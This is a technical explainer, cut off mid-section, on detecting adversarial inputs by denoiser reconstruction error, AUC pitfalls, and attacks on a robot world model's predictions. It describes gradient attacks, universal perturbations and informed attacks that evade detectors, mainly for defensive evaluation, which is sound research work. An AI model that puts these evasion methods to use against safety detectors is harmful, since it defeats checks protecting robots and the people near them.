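# Detecting off-manifold adversarial inputs by checking whether a denoiser reproduces them

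## How a denoiser can reveal an input that does not belong to the data

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model fail. In the standard case, an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives it a wrong label. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a review of methods for spotting such inputs, defines the attacker's task as finding, for a model f and an input x, an x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x). The attacker's budget, ε, usually caps the change to any one input value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to about 3% of its range. An attacker who can inspect the model finds x′ by following the model's gradient.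 The attacker works out which way to push each pixel to increase the model's error, takes a small step, cuts the total change back to within the budget, and repeats. This procedure is usually called projected gradient descent.

A defender can try to harden the model, or can put a detector in front of it. A detector needs some property that attacked inputs have and ordinary ones lack. One candidate is that the attacked input has stopped resembling real data, in a sense that a denoiser can measure. A denoiser is a model trained to recover clean data from data with added noise. An ordinary photograph gives it almost nothing to remove. A photograph carrying a faint pattern that no camera produces should lose that pattern on the way through, so that the output differs from the input. The size of the difference is the reconstruction error, and the detector raises an alarm when it passes a threshold.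 The defender needs no examples of attacks to build such a test, and no clean copy of the suspect input to run it. (Authors usually summarise the result as an AUC, the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one.)

### The data manifold, and a disputed conjecture about it

The test depends on where data lie in the space of possible inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and nearly every such list looks like static. Vincent (2015) explains in lecture slides on autoencoders that natural images occupy a tiny fraction of that space, and that a realistic smooth change from one image to another follows a continuous path within it. This is because a few continuous factors generate much of the variation, such as the pose of a face or the rotation, size and line thickness of a handwritten digit. The thin region in which ordinary data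 lie is called the data manifold, and an input outside it is off-manifold. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, make the stricter assumption that the data of each class lie only on a low-dimensional surface. Real data scatter a little around any such surface, so "thin region" is a safer description.

Li and colleagues also name an assumption behind defences that clean or screen an input with a generative model before a classifier sees it. The "off-manifold" conjecture is that adversarial examples lie far from the data manifold. The intuition is that many more directions lead out of a thin region than along it, and an attacker who cares only about breaking the model has no reason to prefer the few that stay inside. Chen, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, make this argument for robots that use a world model,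 which predicts a short future before the robot acts. Their manifold consists of the futures the model naturally predicts. They argue that almost any wrong direction will corrupt such a prediction, whereas steering it to one particular false future is hard because it requires landing on one particular point of the manifold.

The conjecture has a well-known counterexample. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a dataset whose manifold they could write down exactly. It consists of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point comes from. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million more. They then attacked the network, putting the point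 back on its original sphere after every gradient step so that the search stayed on the data manifold. The attack still found errors. The mean distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The same attack found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions.

A denoiser's reconstruction error cannot distinguish the points on a sphere that the classifier gets wrong from those it gets right. The data are uniform over each sphere, so by symmetry the error is the same at every point of a given sphere. A theorem by Gilmer and colleagues suggests that the difficulty is general, at least for this dataset. If a model has accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to its nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.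 At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, that is roughly 0.10, whatever the architecture. Most errors are then close enough to some ordinary point to count as "adversarial", and Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, there is no hope of finding a property that identifies an adversarial example as the product of tampering.

Gilmer and colleagues are cautious about extending the spheres argument to real data. For MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. They also trained an ordinary convolutional network, which had a lower error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest errors were at distance 1.3. So geometry alone does not force the errors of real networks to be as near as they are. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of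 deep learning, the spheres argument likely does not explain adversarial examples in practice by itself, since real images are not spread uniformly over a sphere and may lie near a structured manifold of much lower dimension.

The spheres show that an adversarial input can lie on the manifold, but they don't show where a given attack's inputs lie. Following only the classifier's gradient does not keep an input on the manifold, so Gilmer and colleagues had to project it back after each step. On real images, attackers can get a similar effect by building the image with a generative model. It seems best to treat the conjecture as a claim about particular attacks on particular data, true of some and false of others.

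### What the best denoiser computes

A denoiser D is trained to recover a clean data point x from a noisy copy y, made by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x. Training penalises the squared distance between D(y) and x. Many clean points could have produced the same y. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each is given y, so the best possible denoiser is D(y) = E[x | y].

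Now let p_σ be the density of the noised data, which is the density of the clean data blurred by a Gaussian of width σ. Each clean point x contributes a Gaussian bump centred on x, and the gradient of that bump at y is the bump's height there times (x − y)/σ². Averaging over all clean points gives

∇p_σ(y) = p_σ(y) · (E[x | y] − y) / σ²

and dividing both sides by p_σ(y) and rearranging gives

D(y) = y + σ² ∇log p_σ(y).

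Statisticians call this Tweedie's formula, and it is used for much more than images. Geneticists, for instance, apply it to the estimated effects of gene variants, which tend to be too large when a study picks out the most striking ones. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* gives the version for noise of unit variance and notes that the expected true value can be calculated from the density of the noisy observations, without knowing how the true values are distributed.

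The score, ∇log p_σ, is the gradient of the log density of noised data, and it points towards more probable inputs. It is different from a detection score, which is the number a detector outputs. Vincent (2011), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Denoising Autoencoders*, showed that training a denoiser amounts to fitting this gradient. A network can't be fitted to the true score directly because the true score is unknown. But for any single training pair, the gradient of the log density of y given x is known and equals (x − y)/σ². Course notes from the University of Washington show why a network can be trained on this known gradient instead. The network's expected squared distances to the known and unknown gradients differ only by a term that does not involve the network, so the same network minimises both.

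Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, extended the result to autoencoders of almost any design. An autoencoder compresses an input and rebuilds it from the compressed form. In their version, as the noise level σ goes to 0, the best reconstruction is x plus σ² times the gradient of the log density of the clean data itself, with an error that vanishes faster than σ².

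Put an input x straight into the best denoiser, then, and the distance it moves is

‖D(x) − x‖ = σ² ‖∇log p_σ(x)‖.

A detector that thresholds reconstruction error is thresholding the length of the score, the gradient of the log density. Near the manifold, the density has a ridge where the score is close to zero, so the denoiser returns the input nearly unchanged. Away from the ridge, the log density falls steeply, so the score is long and points back toward the ridge. Alain and Bengio describe the same behaviour through the derivative of the reconstruction. This derivative is close to 1 in directions along the manifold, so the denoiser copies a displacement, but it is smaller in directions across the manifold, so the denoiser undoes part or all of the displacement.

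A denoiser can also reproduce an input that is far from the data, because the score is a slope, and a slope is zero at a local minimum of the density as well as at a maximum. Alain and Bengio trained a denoising autoencoder on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane, with σ = 0.01, and drew the displacement at each place as an arrow. The arrows pointed to the nearest stretch of spiral and shrank to almost nothing on it, as the theory predicts. They also shrank halfway between two arms of the spiral, where there are no data but the pull of one arm cancels the pull of the other. This refutes earlier work that treated reconstruction error as a measure of how improbable an input is. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, concludes that low reconstruction error cannot be equated with high estimated probability. The plots also make the method look slightly better than it is,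 because Alain and Bengio trained the model several times and chose the two best-looking outcomes. They show another run in which the arrows far from the spiral failed to lead back to it.

### A worked example on a line

In a simple example, points in the plane have a first coordinate drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a second coordinate that is always 0. The manifold is the horizontal axis. Adding noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to each coordinate gives the first a variance of 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 and the second a variance of 0.01, so the score at (x₁, x₂) is (−x₁/1.01, −x₂/0.01). Multiplying the score by σ² = 0.01 gives the denoiser's displacement, (−0.0099 x₁, −x₂). The denoiser moves the first coordinate about 1% of the way towards its mean and sets the second to zero.

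The denoiser therefore moves the clean point (1, 0) by about 0.01. If the point is first shifted off the line to (1, 0.1), the denoiser moves it by about 0.10. If it is instead shifted five times as far along the line, to (1.5, 0), the denoiser moves it by only about 0.015. About 95% of clean points have a first coordinate between −1.96 and 1.96, so the denoiser moves them by at most 0.019. A detection threshold at that value would flag one clean input in twenty and catch (1, 0.1), but miss (1.5, 0). It would also miss shifts from (1, 0) perpendicular to the line that are smaller than about 0.017.

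If the classifier changed its answer between 1 and 1.5, an attacker could exploit that and this detector would miss the attack. The spheres of Gilmer and colleagues are an example of this situation in 500 dimensions. Li and colleagues illustrate a related gap with two rings of points, one per class. A detector that checks only whether an input is probable accepts anything near either ring. One that checks whether the input is probable given the label the classifier assigned also rejects a point on the red ring that was labeled "blue". A plain denoiser is the first kind of detector, since it has no access to the classifier's answer. Li and colleagues argue that a generative model trained separately from the classifier cannot detect an attack that stays on the manifold, because the two models may rely on quite different features of the input.

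### The same test with a flow-matching model

Many recent generative models do not output a clean estimate directly, but in flow matching it can be computed from the network's prediction. Flow matching mixes noise n and a data point x as x_t = (1 − t)n + tx, so that t = 0 is pure noise and t = 1 is pure data. The network learns to predict the velocity x − n, the direction from noise to data. Moving from x_t at the true velocity for the remaining time 1 − t recovers the data point, since (1 − t)n + tx + (1 − t)(x − n) = x. Replacing the true velocity with the network's prediction v gives the clean estimate x_t + (1 − t)v, whose distance from x_t is (1 − t)‖v‖. For a fixed t, ranking inputs by this residual is the same as ranking them by the length of the predicted velocity.

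Chen and colleagues use this form. Their detector runs the world model's own network on a predicted future at t = 0.8, 0.9 and 0.97, averages the length of the velocity over the future frames, and flags the prediction if the average is too high. It needs no further training.

The velocity is not a pure measure of the score, however. The mixing step shrinks the data by the factor t. Undo that by dividing x_t by t, and the result is x plus ordinary Gaussian noise of size σ = (1 − t)/t, to which Tweedie's formula applies. Working it through,

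v = x_t/t + ((1 − t)/t²) · ∇log p_σ(x_t/t).

The first term is the input, slightly enlarged. In the example of the line, if the points are fed in at t = 0.9 without rescaling, the clean point (1, 0) gets a velocity of length 0.98 and the off-line point (1, 0.1) gets one of length 1.40. The ratio of ten has shrunk to less than one and a half. The clean point (1.5, 0) gets a velocity of length 1.46, so it ranks above the attacked point (1, 0.1). The first term causes less trouble in data with thousands of dimensions when the samples vary little in overall size, because it then has nearly the same length for all of them.

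This seems to be true in the robot case. Chen and colleagues report a clean baseline of 0.369 for their detector, well above zero, as expected from the first term. They also tested whether the size of the predicted future alone (its root mean square or its largest value) separates clean from attacked predictions, and it did no better than chance. So the extra term probably raises every detection score there but isn't what separates clean predictions from attacked ones.

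### Adding noise before the test

In the method described so far, the denoiser receives the suspect input unchanged. Chen and colleagues' published algorithm has no step that adds noise first. Other detectors do add noise first, and they measure a quantity that looks similar but behaves differently.

Many denoisers work by predicting noise. Given a noised input, the network outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise in units of σ, and subtracting σε̂ from the input gives the clean estimate. When the network is run on an untouched input x, the residual is D(x) − x = −σε̂, which measures how much noise the network predicts in an input to which none was added. If the tester instead draws known noise ε, adds σε to x and compares the output with the original x, the difference is σ(ε − ε̂), the network's error in predicting the added noise. LaRE², a detector of AI-generated images, uses this error. According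 to the formula given in *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), it adds noise to a compressed version of the image, subtracts the network's prediction from the added noise, squares the difference and averages over several draws.

The two quantities differ clearly in the line example. Without added noise, (1, 0) moves by 0.01 and (1, 0.1) by 0.10. With added noise of σ = 0.1, the denoiser removes the part of the noise that points off the line but leaves most of the part that runs along it, because a point displaced along the line is still a plausible data point. The typical (root-mean-square) distance between the output and the original is then about 0.10 for the clean point and 0.14 for the attacked one. The clean point's distance is thus about ten times larger than without noise, and in a single draw it may well exceed the attacked point's. In this simple case, averaging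 the displacement over many draws before taking its length would recover the noise-free figures, but averaging squared errors would not.

One reason to add noise before denoising is that a denoiser for noise of size σ is trained only on noised data, which in many dimensions lie far from clean data. In *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) use a score model to repair attacked images before classification, and they first add Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25. In 3,072 dimensions, this noise displaces an image by about 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 14, while a perturbation with a budget of 8/255 displaces it by at most 1.7. An image without added noise is therefore unlike the inputs used to train a denoiser for that noise level. Tweedie's formula holds for such an image in principle, but only for the ideal denoiser, and training does little to make a real network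 accurate there. Yoon and colleagues also add noise because it screens out the much smaller perturbation. This helps with repair but hinders detection, because the detector has to find the perturbation.

### Choosing the noise level

Every version of the test has a noise level to set, and the line shows what goes wrong at either end, provided the data get a little thickness. Let the second coordinate be a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02, in place of exactly 0. An ordinary clean point is then (1, 0.02), and (1, 0.1) is five standard deviations out. For the ideal denoiser the distances are:

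| Noise level σ | Clean point (1, 0.02) moves by | Attacked point (1, 0.1) moves by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.00025 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.510 |

At σ = 1 the denoiser treats half the variation along the line as noise and pulls every point halfway to the middle, which hides the attacked point's extra displacement. Alain and Bengio saw the same effect when they drew samples from a trained denoiser. With too much training noise, a denoiser learns a "blurry" version of the density and loses the details.

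At σ = 0.001 the denoiser returns every input almost unchanged. The attacked point still moves five times as far as the clean one, so this setting would not hurt detection with an ideal denoiser. But a trained network makes errors, and an output error of even 0.001 would mask both movements. Alain and Bengio also point out that with very low noise, the network is never trained on points at any appreciable distance from the manifold. Its behaviour there is therefore arbitrary, even though detection depends on its being accurate at those points.

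The useful noise level is larger than both the thickness of the data and the network's errors, but much smaller than the variation along the manifold. Nobody can measure these lengths directly on a real dataset, so people choose the noise level by rule of thumb or trial and error. Yoon and colleagues chose 0.25 using a heuristic from kernel methods, the median distance between pairs of images divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. Alain and Bengio settled on 0.1 after some tuning, for data that ranged over roughly −1.5 to 1.5 in each of ten dimensions. Chen and colleagues used three levels, equivalent to ordinary added noise with σ of 0.25, 0.11 and 0.03.

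## How detectors are scored: AUC, false alarms and small samples

A denoiser-based detector raises an alarm when its detection score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that do. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, and the AUC (often written AUROC) is the area under that curve.

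In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explain to radiologists why the AUC equals the probability of ranking a random pair correctly. Their pairs consist of one diseased and one healthy patient, instead of one attacked and one clean input. The AUC can be estimated by comparing every diseased patient with every healthy one, scoring each pair 1 for a correct ranking, ½ for a tie and 0 for a wrong ranking, and averaging the scores.

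The table does this for an invented detector with four clean and four attacked inputs.

| Attacked input's score | Clean 0.10 | Clean 0.20 | Clean 0.30 | Clean 0.50 | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Thirteen of the sixteen pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. The curve gives the same number. As the threshold drops from above every score, the curve goes up by a quarter each time the threshold passes an attacked input and right by a quarter each time it passes a clean one. The height of the curve at each step to the right is the share of attacked inputs that score higher than the clean input just passed. The four heights are 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, which average about 0.81.

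The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score in the table would leave it unchanged, and so would raising the top attacked input's score from 0.90 to 90. Hanley and McNeil stress that the AUC therefore needs no assumption about the shape of either group's distribution. The drawback is that it doesn't measure how wide the gap between the groups is.

### What an AUC below one half means

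A detector that assigns scores at random has an expected AUC of 0.5. An AUC of 1.0 means every attacked input scores higher than every clean one, so some threshold separates the two groups without error. Below 0.5, attacked inputs tend to score as more normal than clean ones. For a denoiser, that would mean it tends to change attacked inputs less than clean ones.

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) used an image classifier's confidence as a detector, treating low confidence as suspicious. They attacked 14 classifiers with projected gradient descent, and the AUC was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. The attack makes the classifier very confident in the wrong class, so the attacked images looked less suspicious than the clean ones, increasingly so as the budget grew. Treating high confidence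 as suspicious instead would turn 0.023 into 0.977.

An AUC near 0 is thus strong evidence that the detector's scores are reversed. Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, call a detector with an AUC of 0 "entirely inaccurate". In the tests where they got that figure, their detectors gave nearly every image the same verdict, so about half the verdicts were right. But the scores separated clean and adversarial images perfectly, in the wrong order.

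A defender can reverse the rule only if they know in advance which way attacks will push the score. If they don't, they can use a two-sided threshold, which raises an alarm for unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. But the two ends must then share the tolerated false alarms, so a 5% allowance might be split into 2.5% for each. The ordinary AUC can't show whether a two-sided threshold would help. If half the attacked inputs scored below every clean input and half scored above, the AUC would be exactly 0.5, yet a two-sided threshold could catch them all.

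### The threshold and the choice of clean inputs

A high AUC shows that some threshold would separate the clean and attacked test inputs well, but not that the detector uses that threshold. Sterneck and colleagues' detector is a small network that takes the internal values of an image classifier as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1. They trained one version on a single-step attack and tested it on a weak form of projected gradient descent. The AUC was 0.999, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 the detector classified almost every attacked image as clean, so its accuracy was 0.504 on a test set that was half clean and half attacked.

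The detector missed attacks because all the scores were tiny. About 99% of the clean images scored 0.001 or less, and over 99% of the missed attacked images scored higher. Sterneck and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.001 would have caught over 99% of the attacks. They identified this threshold after seeing the attacked images' scores, but a defender could have found nearly the same one from clean images alone by taking the score that 99% of them stay below.

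This suggests that the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate is more useful to report. The tester sets the threshold so that a chosen share of clean inputs, say 1%, raises an alarm, then measures the share of attacks caught. McNeil and Hanley (1984) show how to calculate confidence limits for this rate. Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at the same false-positive rate. Suppose one detector scores 90% of attacks above every clean input and the other 10% below every clean input. Its AUC is 0.90, and it catches 90% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Another detector scores 10% of clean inputs above every attack and ranks everything else correctly. Its AUC is also 0.90, but it catches no attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, because a threshold high enough to exclude most of those clean inputs also excludes every attack.

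The choice of clean inputs matters as much as the choice of threshold, as a medical example shows. In *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026) selected ten genes whose activity in the blood distinguishes patients with sepsis from healthy people. On a separate group of 28 patients and 25 healthy volunteers, the AUC was 1.000. When they compared sepsis patients with 75 intensive-care patients who had no infection, the same selection procedure gave an AUC of 0.730. At a threshold of 0.5, it labelled 70 of those 75 patients septic. Doctors need a blood test for the second comparison, because they can tell an intensive-care patient from a healthy volunteer without one.

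Kolev and colleagues also tested whether their perfect score depended on their particular ten genes. Of 2,000 random sets of ten genes, 12.5% also had a perfect AUC, and the average was 0.960. Age and sex alone gave an AUC of 0.884. When two groups differ in many ways, almost any measurement separates them, so a perfect AUC is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it. A denoiser-based detector needs similar controls, such as Chen and colleagues' test using only the size of a predicted future.

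### How rare attacks are

The AUC compares attacked inputs with clean ones, so it does not depend on how many there are of each. But the number of each largely decides what an alarm is worth. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches every attack but also raises an alarm for 5% of clean inputs. Out of 1,000 inputs, it raises 1 real alarm and 0.05 × 999 ≈ 50 false ones. Only about 2% of its alarms are real. In general, if a share π of inputs are attacks,

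share of alarms that are real = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Getting the share up to one half in this example would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, roughly the same as the share of attacks.

Test sets hide this problem because they usually contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. On a half-attacked test set, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The sepsis model shows the effect in real data. In the comparison with intensive-care patients, 77% of its positive results were correct, barely above the 76% of people in that comparison who had sepsis. If 10% had sepsis, about 10.5% of its positive results would be correct.

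In 2000, Stefan Axelsson described this problem in network intrusion detection as the base-rate fallacy, which means judging an alarm by the detector's error rate while forgetting how rare attacks are. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100, with a rare exception at 1 in 1,000. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) warns that even a 1% rate means thousands of false alarms a day at realistic traffic volumes.

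*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a detector of malicious commands produced far more false alarms in practice than its developers expected. They preferred to keep the alarms and have human analysts review them, because a stricter threshold would have missed real attacks. That is reasonable when an alarm can wait for an analyst, but less so for a robot that must act on its prediction within a second. If such a robot checked one prediction per second, a false-positive rate of 5% would interrupt it 180 times an hour.

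### Eight clean inputs and eight attacked ones

A perfect AUC, such as the one Chen and colleagues report, means much less on a handful of inputs than on thousands. A test with eight clean and eight attacked inputs has 64 clean-attacked pairs, so without ties the AUC can only move in steps of 1/64, or about 0.016. The false-positive rate moves in steps of 12.5 percentage points, so the test cannot distinguish a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% from one with a rate of 5%, a difference that would decide whether the detector is usable.

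Suppose none of the eight clean inputs raises an alarm. If the true false-positive rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)⁸, which falls to 5% when p is about 31%. So zero false alarms in eight is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%, using a one-sided 95% bound. By the same arithmetic, catching all eight attacks is compatible with a true-positive rate as low as 69%. The bound on false alarms shrinks slowly as the sample grows:

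| Clean inputs tested, with no false alarm | Upper 95% bound on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 1 in 1,000 inputs is an attack, a user would need the test result in the last row to be confident that about half of the detector's alarms were real. The bounds assume that the clean inputs are independent draws from those the detector will meet in use. Near-copies of the same scene add much less information than the same number of independent inputs. Testers often look at the scores first and then set the threshold just above the highest clean one, which guarantees zero false alarms on the eight clean inputs. The 31% bound still holds. If the threshold is exactly at the highest of eight clean scores, the next clean input has a 1 in 9 chance of exceeding it.

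A perfect ranking is nevertheless good evidence that the detector's scores are related to the attack. If they were unrelated, every way of distributing eight "attacked" labels among sixteen inputs would be equally likely. There are 16!/(8! × 8!) = 12,870 ways, and only one ranks all the attacked inputs above the clean ones. If each attacked input is an altered copy of one of the clean ones, the fair comparison swaps labels only within each pair. That leaves 2⁸ = 256 arrangements, so the chance is 1 in 256, which is still small.

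A detector can get a measured AUC of 1 in a small test even when its true AUC is lower. Suppose the clean and attacked scores follow normal distributions of equal width, and the true AUC is 0.95. In a test with eight clean and eight attacked inputs, this detector would produce a perfect ranking about 28% of the time, yet it catches only half of all attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Putting an error bar on a perfect AUC is awkward, because the usual methods break down there. Hanley and McNeil use a standard error given by

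SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (mn),

where θ is the AUC and m and n are the numbers of attacked and clean inputs. Q₁ is the probability that two random attacked inputs both outscore one random clean input, and Q₂ is the probability that one random attacked input outscores two random clean inputs. In their own example, a radiologist rated brain scans of 51 patients with disease and 58 without. The AUC was 0.893 and the standard error 0.032, so even 109 patients left an uncertainty of about 0.06 either way. When the ranking in the sample is perfect, θ, Q₁ and Q₂ all come out as 1, every term vanishes and the formula gives an error of zero. Resampling the data doesn't help, because every resample is perfectly ranked too.

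Kolev and colleagues, who reported an AUC of 1.000, warn against treating all the pairs as independent trials and computing an ordinary interval for a proportion. With eight positive and eight negative inputs, that would put the lower limit at 0.94. But the 64 pairs share only 16 inputs, so one unusual input would spoil several pairs at once. Kolev and colleagues instead count only comparisons that use no person twice, which gave them 25 comparisons and a lower bound of 0.887. (They attribute this figure to the rule of three, a shortcut that would give 0.88, but it is the exact binomial bound.) With eight inputs on each side, there are eight such comparisons, and the exact bound is 0.05^(1/8), or 0.69. This bound is conservative because it ignores most of the pairs, but it does not overstate the precision of a small sample. Kolev and colleagues also recommend reporting the gap between the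 lowest positive score and the highest negative score, which the AUC does not measure.

### Who made the attacked inputs

More data would tighten all these bounds, but only for attacks made in the same way as those in the test. The AUC describes a randomly chosen attacked input, and a real attacker does not choose at random. An informed attacker, who knows the detector and optimises against it, searches for inputs that both fool the model and have a low detection score. An AUC computed on attacks that were not optimised to keep that score low does not measure how hard such inputs are to find.

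Kalita and Singh's detector checks whether a classifier's answer survives six mild changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. Against an attack that ignored the detector, it had an AUC of 0.76 at a budget of 8/255. They then added a term to the attack that rewarded stable answers. With a heavy weight on that term, the AUC fell to 0.05 because the attacked images had become more stable than clean ones, but the attack changed the classifier's answer in only 9% of cases, down from 100%. Kalita and Singh conclude that an attacker can rarely fool the model and keep its answer stable at the same time. Their results with a lighter weight give less support to this conclusion, since the attack succeeded 86% of the time and the AUC was 0.67. Neither figure measures how often an attack both fools the classifier and escapes the detector at a stated false-positive rate, which is what a defender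 would want to know.

Averaging over several attacks doesn't solve the problem either. One of Sterneck and colleagues' detectors had an AUC of 1.0 against each of five attacks designed without regard to it. Against five informed versions, which took the detector into account, the AUC was at most 0.005 for three and 1.0 for the two strongest, whose large changes made them easy to detect. The average is about 0.4, but an attacker will use one of the three that evade the detector. Sterneck and colleagues let the informed attacker alter values inside the network as well as the image, which they acknowledge is much harder in practice.

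## Corrupted predictions in a robot world model: the detector that reached AUC 1.0

In June 2026 Chen, Ji and Guo reported an AUC of 1.0 for a detector of corrupted predictions in LingBot-VA, a model that controls robot arms by first predicting the next camera images. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how LingBot-VA works. One part of the model, built from a video generator, predicts the next few frames in compressed form by removing noise step by step. A smaller part then computes the movements that would turn the present scene into the predicted one. The robot carries out those movements, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

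Software other than the controller can also use the predicted future. A safety gate can block a movement whose predicted outcome looks wrong. In model-predictive control, a planner has the model predict the outcomes of several candidate movements and picks the best. Chen and colleagues use the word "oracle" for any component that relies on the prediction being accurate. They argue that an attacker can mislead an oracle even when the robot's controller would still have worked.

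The attacker in the study makes a small change to the camera image. Every step from the image to the predicted future is differentiable, so an attacker with access to the model can run projected gradient descent through the whole chain, looking for the change within the budget that moves the future furthest. Chen and colleagues measure the result as

corruption = 1 − cos(z′, z),

where z is the future the model predicts from the clean image and z′ the one it predicts from the altered image, both written as long lists of numbers. Corruption is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Only an experimenter can compute it, because it needs the clean future for comparison.

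In the abstract, the attack is roughly 60 times as strong as random noise of the same size. That advantage depends heavily on the budget, as one of their sweeps shows:

| Budget ε | Corruption from the attack | Corruption from random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 0.282 | 0.033 |
| 0.4 | 0.378 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.545 | 0.266 |

The attack is about 24 times as strong as noise at the smallest of these budgets and only twice as strong at the largest. A corruption of 0.282 corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees between the two futures.

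These budgets may be large for the field. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) attacks related robot models with a budget of 0.06 on pixel values from −1 to 1, which it equates to about 8/255 on the usual colour scale. If the budgets in the table use the same scale, 0.1 is about 13/255 and 0.4 is about 51/255, a fifth of the range.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether one fixed change would work on many scenes. They optimised it on four tasks and applied it unaltered to four others, where it produced a corruption of 0.199, against 0.039 for random noise. On the original four tasks, it produced 0.356, against 0.034 for noise. An attacker therefore doesn't have to compute a new change for every camera frame, though a fixed one loses nearly half its effect on unfamiliar tasks.

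### Corrupting a future and steering it

The case for a denoiser-based detector rests on the first section's argument that steering a prediction to a chosen false future is harder than spoiling it. Suppose a robot is about to put a bowl on a plate. If an attacker only wants the prediction to be wrong, a smeared gripper, a dissolving bowl or any of countless other defects is enough, and nearly all of these lie off the manifold and should look unnatural to a denoiser. To make the robot predict that the bowl will land on the stove, the attacker has to keep the bowl, gripper and background consistent with each other.

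The limited experiments are consistent with this account. When Chen and colleagues tried to steer the prediction to a chosen scene, the decoded images did not visibly change, and the attack changed a verifier's verdict in none of eight attempts. But untargeted corruption changed a verdict at a budget of just 0.1.

They then say that being off the manifold is part of what it means to corrupt a prediction. This doesn't follow from their own measure. They define corruption as the distance from one clean future, so a coherent prediction of the bowl on the stove would score high while lying on the manifold. Attackers apparently struggle to produce such futures, and this protects the detector. But that difficulty is an empirical matter, and eight failures are consistent with a success rate well above zero.

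Besides spoiling the prediction or steering it to one chosen scene, an attacker might accept any false future that looks natural, such as the bowl on the stove, still in the gripper, or an inch to the left of the plate. Far more predictions would satisfy this attacker than one who needs a particular scene. I expect the difficulty to fall somewhere between the two cases Chen and colleagues describe, but their targeted experiment can't show where. Their test of an attacker who knows the detector, which the next section covers, comes closer to this case.

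*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same idea to ordinary prediction errors in another world model, DINO-WM, in two simulated navigation tasks with no attacker. The method trains a separate network on real transitions to estimate the score, and uses the score's length to flag predicted states that could not really occur. The best AUC was 0.80. The paper reports that part of the prediction error ran along the data manifold, where a denoiser cannot detect it. It also distinguishes states that no action could produce from states that are possible but would not follow from the action taken, such as a robot turning left after a command to turn right. A natural-looking false future resembles the second kind. The result shows that a wrong prediction can still look natural, although an optimised attack may well leave the manifold more sharply than an ordinary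 error does.

### How the detector works

The detector feeds LingBot-VA's predicted future back into the model's network at t = 0.8, 0.9 and 0.97. The detection score is the average length of the velocity the network outputs. Unlike the corruption measure, this score needs no clean future for comparison.

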